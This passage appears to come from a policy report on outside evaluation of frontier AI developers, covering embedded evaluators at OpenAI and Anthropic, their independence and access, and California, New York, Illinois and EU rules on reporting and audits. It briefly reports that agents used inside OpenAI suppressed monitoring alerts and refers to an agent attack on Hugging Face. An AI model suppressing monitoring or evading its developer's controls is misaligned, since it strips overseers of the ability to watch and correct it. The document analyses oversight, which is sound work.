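The scope of METR's assessment at OpenAI is also "less expansive" than METR proposed in October, according to an OpenAI footnote cited in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had written that outside researchers would ideally have the same kind of access to code and infrastructure as an employee. Mother Jones also reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an evaluator's team. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over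 copyright, but readers can check its main points against the announcements.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It calls the agreements a first phase and says they support its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He is glad the assessments are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to allow them, and hopes they will lead to something better.

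On a plain reading, the critics are right about the present terms, because an employee can normally talk to colleagues without asking the company to choose them. It is less certain that OpenAI has abandoned the promise, since a first phase could lead to wider access. OpenAI could clarify its position by publishing the date of the next phase and the access it will add.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees made critics more suspicious. Boise State Public Radio reports that the three later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. The station's report gives no reason for the dismissals, so they are weak evidence of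 OpenAI's motives. Korbak's criticism of the access terms is better supported, because OpenAI and the evaluators have published much of what they agreed.

Companies also have good reason to fear that evaluators could take secrets to a rival, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Thieves can also target an evaluator. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers did not reach any sensitive information.

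This fear justifies some restrictions better than others. Slack messages contain much about products and finances that is irrelevant to safety, so OpenAI has some reason to keep outsiders from reading all of them. It has less reason to choose whom they interview, because an approved employee may know as many secrets as anyone else. Anthropic has similar secrets, but it excluded certain subjects, such as model architecture, instead of limiting whom METR could interview.

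### Independence and numbers

Anthropic's arrangements have critics too. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether its approach will create meaningful oversight.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, provides one standard for judging the arrangements. It calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with the company. It also calls for them to disclose their methods, their access and the terms they work under.

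Accenture does not appear to meet the condition on other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture therefore stands to lose more than an evaluation contract if it offends Anthropic. METR is in a better position because it takes donations rather than fees, although developers give it free use of their models.

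Anthropic compares its approach to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, and says that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Krell's firm sells security services, but his point about numbers is sound. Rotation would also help because people find it harder to criticise colleagues they have sat beside for a year.

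### From access to evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, addresses how to ensure that the results are useful now that companies have promised to let evaluators in. Its title states the basic objection to judging these agreements by access alone. Once inside, evaluators still have to find the relevant records, interpret them correctly and publish enough for others to judge the conclusion before their work counts as evidence.

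Finding the relevant records is hard because AI agents produce so many. If a serious problem appears in one transcript in 1,000, an evaluator who reads 500 chosen at random has only a 39 per cent chance of seeing it. A targeted search is more likely to find the problem, but only if the evaluator can guess what it looks like.

OpenAI first offered the three researchers investigating the Hugging Face incident two days on site and later extended this to six, according to Mother Jones. They had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

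Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, see this as a general problem, because the tools evaluators use to inspect agents also need evaluating. An evaluator could measure their reliability by planting examples of misbehaviour in the records and counting how many the tools find. If the tools found 60 of 100, an empty search would not be strong evidence that nothing had happened. Even this count could overstate their reliability, because real misbehaviour might be harder to spot.

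Evaluators also need to be clear about what they are measuring. Chen and colleagues report that it remains unclear what counts as a good evaluation, and that results at one level may not apply at another. For example, a model that behaves well alone may behave differently in a group of agents.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

A study METR published on 5 November shows that outsiders can learn a lot from deep access, but that little of it may reach the public. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and that METR also interviewed employees.

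METR's work began before Anthropic's embedded programme and is separate from it, according to a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR had the kind of access that embedded evaluators want, including benchmark scores for unreleased models.

METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. If progress was steady over those two years, the past year was "twice as fast" as the one before. But if the pace had been rising by the same factor every year, the past year would have been only about 1.6 times as fast as the year before it. A reader would need the scores for each year to choose between these two patterns.

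The share of the speed-up that comes from AI is even harder to establish, because a company can also improve its models faster by buying more computing power or hiring more researchers. To separate these causes, METR would need to estimate how fast Anthropic would have progressed with the same people and computers but without AI's help. METR's team had some disagreements and uncertainty about its estimates.

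The company's view is close to METR's. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

METR's estimate does not by itself contradict a finding in a model card, such as the card for Mythos 5.2. A card's findings concern a particular model, while METR measured a whole company's progress over a year, most of which had passed before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. A company's pace could double through many small contributions from several models, even if none of them could do a researcher's job alone. To compare the two directly, an evaluator would have to measure how much faster Anthropic's researchers worked with Mythos 5.2 than without it.

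Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. "We redacted a lot", McCandlish wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

That is a good argument for withholding research methods, but the details that could help a rival are also the ones readers need to check how much of the speed-up comes from AI. The public therefore has METR's judgement, which is better than Anthropic's alone, but not the evidence behind it. A second evaluator with the same access could test that judgement without publishing anything sensitive. McCandlish also promised a separate analysis by Anthropic, which would help most if it used the same measure and dates as METR's.

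### How much covers biology and cybersecurity

Of the seven arrangements, only SecureBio's work at Anthropic clearly concerns biology, and none is primarily about how much a model could help a human attacker break into computers. OpenAI says its initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use. METR's brief at Anthropic covers risks in general, so its team could look at biology or cybersecurity, but Anthropic compares the team to colleagues who work on alignment risk.

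Some of the alignment work is relevant to cybersecurity, because an evaluator who studies whether agents attack systems without permission will learn something about how well they attack. But an agent that never exceeds its instructions could still be very useful to a criminal who gives it harmful ones. Apollo could confirm all four of its claims about such a model without assessing that danger.

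Apollo's method would suit the capability findings in model cards well. Take Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, the threshold for help with novel weapons. An embedded evaluator could test claims such as these:

- The checkpoint that Anthropic tested is the one that customers use.
- The participants' reports, and the graders' notes on them, support the published scores.
- The card includes every relevant test that Anthropic ran.
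- No expert on Anthropic's staff disagreed with the conclusion, or the card describes the disagreement.

None of these would require the evaluator to publish anything dangerous. The evaluator could read the transcripts on Anthropic's computers and report only which claims they had confirmed. The best reason for keeping biology tests from the public, the fear of spreading hazardous details, is therefore a weak reason for keeping them from a vetted evaluator. Even if all four claims were confirmed, a 16-hour exercise might not be able to reveal that a model could replace a rare expert, so the evaluator would also need to judge the test itself.

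SecureBio has the expertise for this work, but it is in the tier with the least freedom to publish. Anthropic has reason to be cautious, because a careless report on biology could help someone build a weapon. But the power to approve the whole report goes further than this risk requires, since Anthropic could also use it to block criticism that contains nothing hazardous. Anthropic could instead give SecureBio METR's terms, with a redaction category for dangerous biological details and the right to say publicly whether each redaction was justified.

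## Laws on reporting, outside evaluation and researcher access

A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can later narrow the terms or end the arrangement. Laws can require companies to publish model cards and admit an auditor or regulator, penalize false statements, and protect researchers who test a model without permission. The European Union, California, Illinois and New York have each adopted some of these measures. In the EU, and in Illinois from 2028, an auditor or regulator gains the right to see more of the evidence on biology and cybersecurity, but the public will still see roughly what model cards contain now.

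### A duty to publish

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the template for the other two state laws. It covers developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. By the time such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A model card that contains these summaries satisfies the duty, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

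California has made part of the model card compulsory, but the law requires less than the better cards already contain. The required summary need not name the checkpoint, describe the elicitation, give the number of runs or state the result that would have crossed a threshold. The law encourages but does not require developers to follow industry best practice on these points, so a card could fail to meet most of the STREAM checklist and still comply.

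The law may do more to prevent companies from leaving out tests. On a natural reading, the duty covers every assessment of catastrophic risk that a company does under its own published safety framework, so omitting one because its results were unwelcome would be a violation. The duty may not cover tests that a company treats as exploratory, as OpenAI does with Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk differently for biology and cybersecurity. In both cases, the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition includes a model that gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon, but it includes cyberattacks only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. A developer could therefore argue that the law does not require it to report how much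 a model helps human hackers.

If a company uses a model only internally, it does not have to publish a report. It sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments, normally every three months, and the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. The state, like the public, does not receive the test records.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). One remaining difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier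 AI Models*, 2026). According to the summary site PolicyRisk, the office can require extra reporting, such as follow-ups after incidents. New York could perhaps use these powers to ask for better evidence without passing another law, but the powers PolicyRisk lists do not include testing models or inspecting a company's records on site.

### Penalties for misleading statements

SB 53 forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a smaller share for a larger one. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and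 Consumer Protection Committee. They also added an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

The exception protects honest mistakes. If a company reasonably concludes that its model has not reached CB-2, and a better test later proves it wrong, the company has not broken the rule. The exception would not protect a company that knew its experts had produced a workable weapons plan with the model and wrote that they had not. The rule therefore deters lying more than it deters weak testing.

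Someone still has to discover the lie, and an employee may be the person most likely to reveal it. Developers must keep for five years whatever they redact from a published document, but this duty does not cover transcripts that were never part of it. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The law does not list outside evaluators, so an OpenAI employee who confided in Apollo's team would have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

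*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that the rule gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is a fair worry about interviews and blog posts, but it applies less to model cards, where the duty to publish prevents a large developer from staying silent. A cautious company could still write its summaries so vaguely that nobody could prove them false, because the law sets no minimum level of detail.

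### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled the public. He calls the result a public nuisance and accuses OpenAI of unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices.

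No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

The complaint appears to rest mainly on public material. The Associated Press describes passages that draw on OpenAI's own publications, including its report that agents used inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts. California Attorney General Rob Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in September. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes the complaint, which dismisses the company's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Those communications are the main sign that the state had any non-public evidence. If this account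 is right, even a state with subpoena power had obtained few internal records after about two months. It may get more if the case proceeds, because a court can order OpenAI to produce them.

The suit could also discourage companies from publishing candid findings, since Bonta would have had less to quote from a company that had published less. But he also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so publishing nothing would have been risky too. A detailed legal duty to publish would reduce this problem by making every large developer disclose the same things.

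News reports mention no claim under SB 53. One possible reason is that most of the incidents companies must report under the law involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and accounts of the Hugging Face attack mention none of these. Companies must also report when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Another possible reason is that Bonta can seek profits under the laws he chose, whereas SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation.

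### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator far more access. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Providers of such models must evaluate them and reduce the risks. They can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed that year and Meta declined to sign. Companies that do not sign must show compliance another way.

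A signatory sends the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it releases a model, or shortly afterwards in some cases. The report must justify the company's decision that the risk is acceptable and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This comes close to the detail that Reed and colleagues found missing from all three 2025 cards they studied. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If one transcript in ten contained a flaw, five samples would include a flawed one only 41 per cent of the time.

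The code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model, unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or the company looked early for qualified evaluators through a public call and found none. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its decision.

The exception for similar models saves work on minor updates, but it could let a company skip outside testing based on a comparison like Anthropic's between Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. The code limits this danger by requiring that the newer model score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, so a model that was modestly better at biology should not qualify.

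Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these rules and evaluate models itself. Article 92 of the Act allows it to evaluate a model to judge compliance, if the documents it requested are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A company that refuses access or gives misleading information in reply to a formal request risks a fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

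These powers could let officials rerun a biology test on the checkpoint that the developer used. But the Commission does not have to evaluate a model, and it needs staff who can design and interpret such a test. Much of what it learns will stay confidential. The code asks companies to publish a summary of the Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and lets them remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards.

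### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers, under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

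Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. That description is accurate for compliance, but an auditor could confirm that a company published its summaries, followed its framework and put a senior person in charge without checking whether any of its biology scores were right.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version that predates the signed act, offers auditors a way to go further because it puts the ban on misleading statements in the same section that they have to check. An auditor who takes this seriously would have to ask whether a claim such as "not CB-2" misrepresents the evidence. The text also gives the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company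 publishes, but it does not specify how many transcripts to read or whether to repeat a test. The company's own framework also matters, because an auditor can check a promise to run each test five times much more easily than a promise to test "appropriately".

In that version, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor's report must describe the methods used and the type of information reviewed. State officials receive the redacted report, so the auditor might be the only outsider to see the full evidence.

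An annual audit will also come too late for many decisions. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within months of each other, and a yearly audit could cover both only after customers had been using them for some time.

### Rules for auditors nobody has to hire

In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations must manage conflicts of interest, and their pay cannot depend on their findings. The law explicitly does not require developers to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Each organisation will report annually on its methods, governance and funding. These reports will help the public judge the auditors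 but will not reveal what they found.

An early version of the bill, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave developers a reason to volunteer for certification. If a state-approved body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care. Opponents could fairly argue that developers could then use a lenient certificate as an easy legal defense. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it. This better protects people a model harms, but gives developers less reason to pay for an audit.

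The companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors will have to meet independence standards, and the public will be able to report misconduct. Illinois begins its compulsory audits a year before the registry is due.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 also asks for an outside auditor, but nobody can enforce it, whereas a company without an auditor would face a penalty in Illinois. President Donald Trump signed the accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and called it "morally binding". The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The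 accord may still have some effect, because a company that signed in public might be embarrassed to explain why it had no auditor.

### Researchers who test without permission

Independent researchers who try to break a product's safeguards may violate its terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to make two promises to researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing their findings. The company would not sue them (a legal safe harbour), and it would not suspend their accounts for the research (a technical safe harbour), with an independent party reviewing disputes over suspensions.

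The second promise is needed because a ban can end a study as effectively as a lawsuit. A researcher testing whether a model helps with dangerous DNA orders will look much like someone trying to place one to an automated filter. The best objection to the proposal is that a malicious user could therefore claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet people in advance, so that the developer would not have to choose who evaluates its models.

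Protections for outside researchers have been only partly adopted. The clearest version is in the EU code, whose signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators who receive access to study a model after release, provided they protect user data, avoid endangering the public and follow a disclosure procedure. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The promise covers evaluators the company has accepted, so it does little for someone testing without permission. In the United States, the Copyright Office declined in 2024 to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on circumventing digital locks. SB 53 and the Illinois act protect employees who report dangers but have no equivalent protection for outside researchers.

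A full safe harbour would mainly improve the evidence on safeguards, because it would let more people look for jailbreaks and publish what they found.

### Who sees the evidence

| Regime | Who can see more than the card | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Office receives the Model Report and can test the model; external evaluators test it unless an exception applies | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce the risk |
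| California | The Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries about internal use; the attorney general can issue subpoenas | Summaries of assessments and results, usually in the card |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The auditor | Summaries of assessments and results; a redacted audit report each year |
| New York, from 2027 | A state office receives filings and can make rules on reporting | Disclosures similar to California's |
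| White House Accord | An external auditor, on terms that no law sets | Whatever the company decides to publish |

None of these regimes guarantees that an independent expert will read the full biological or cyber evidence behind a finding before the model goes on sale. The EU comes closest, because its code requires outside testing in many cases and its regulator can demand the rest of the evidence.

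### Cost, secrecy and a shortage of auditors

Industry groups, including TechCA, opposed the auditor registry, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*. Cost was part of the case against it. California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the state agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That is a lot for a list of auditors, particularly if few register. The final law lets the agency charge registration fees, and Illinois will recover its administrative costs from large developers. The developers also pay for their own audits, but the Illinois audit requirement applies only to those with more than $500 million in revenue, so small companies are exempt.

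Companies would also face separate laws in each state, but the burden is smaller because the three laws share nearly identical definitions and requirements. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the common approach as the basis for a national standard. Under the engrossed Illinois text, a developer can follow a federal rule instead only if that rule also requires comparably strong independent audits.

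A more serious objection is that an auditor who reads biology transcripts could leak something dangerous. On-site review and a ban on copying reduce this risk, and all these laws let developers redact what they publish. California and Illinois also require developers to describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of material they removed and why.

The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem. Before Illinois enacted its law, Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor that writes about compliance, warned that the necessary auditing industry "doesn't yet exist at scale". The work requires people who understand both frontier models and formal auditing, and the ban on financial interests further reduces the number who qualify. A strict reading of the ban might exclude Accenture from auditing Anthropic, because the two companies have a joint business group.

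Illinois has given developers and auditors about 18 months to prepare, and its law lets an auditor contract with technical specialists. An accounting firm could hire biologists and security researchers for the parts of an audit it cannot judge itself. Requiring audits may also lead more firms to train staff, because few will do so for audits that nobody has to buy. Until enough firms have trained staff, a state could direct the available specialists to the findings where a mistake would be most dangerous, such as a claim that a model falls just short of the highest threshold in biology.
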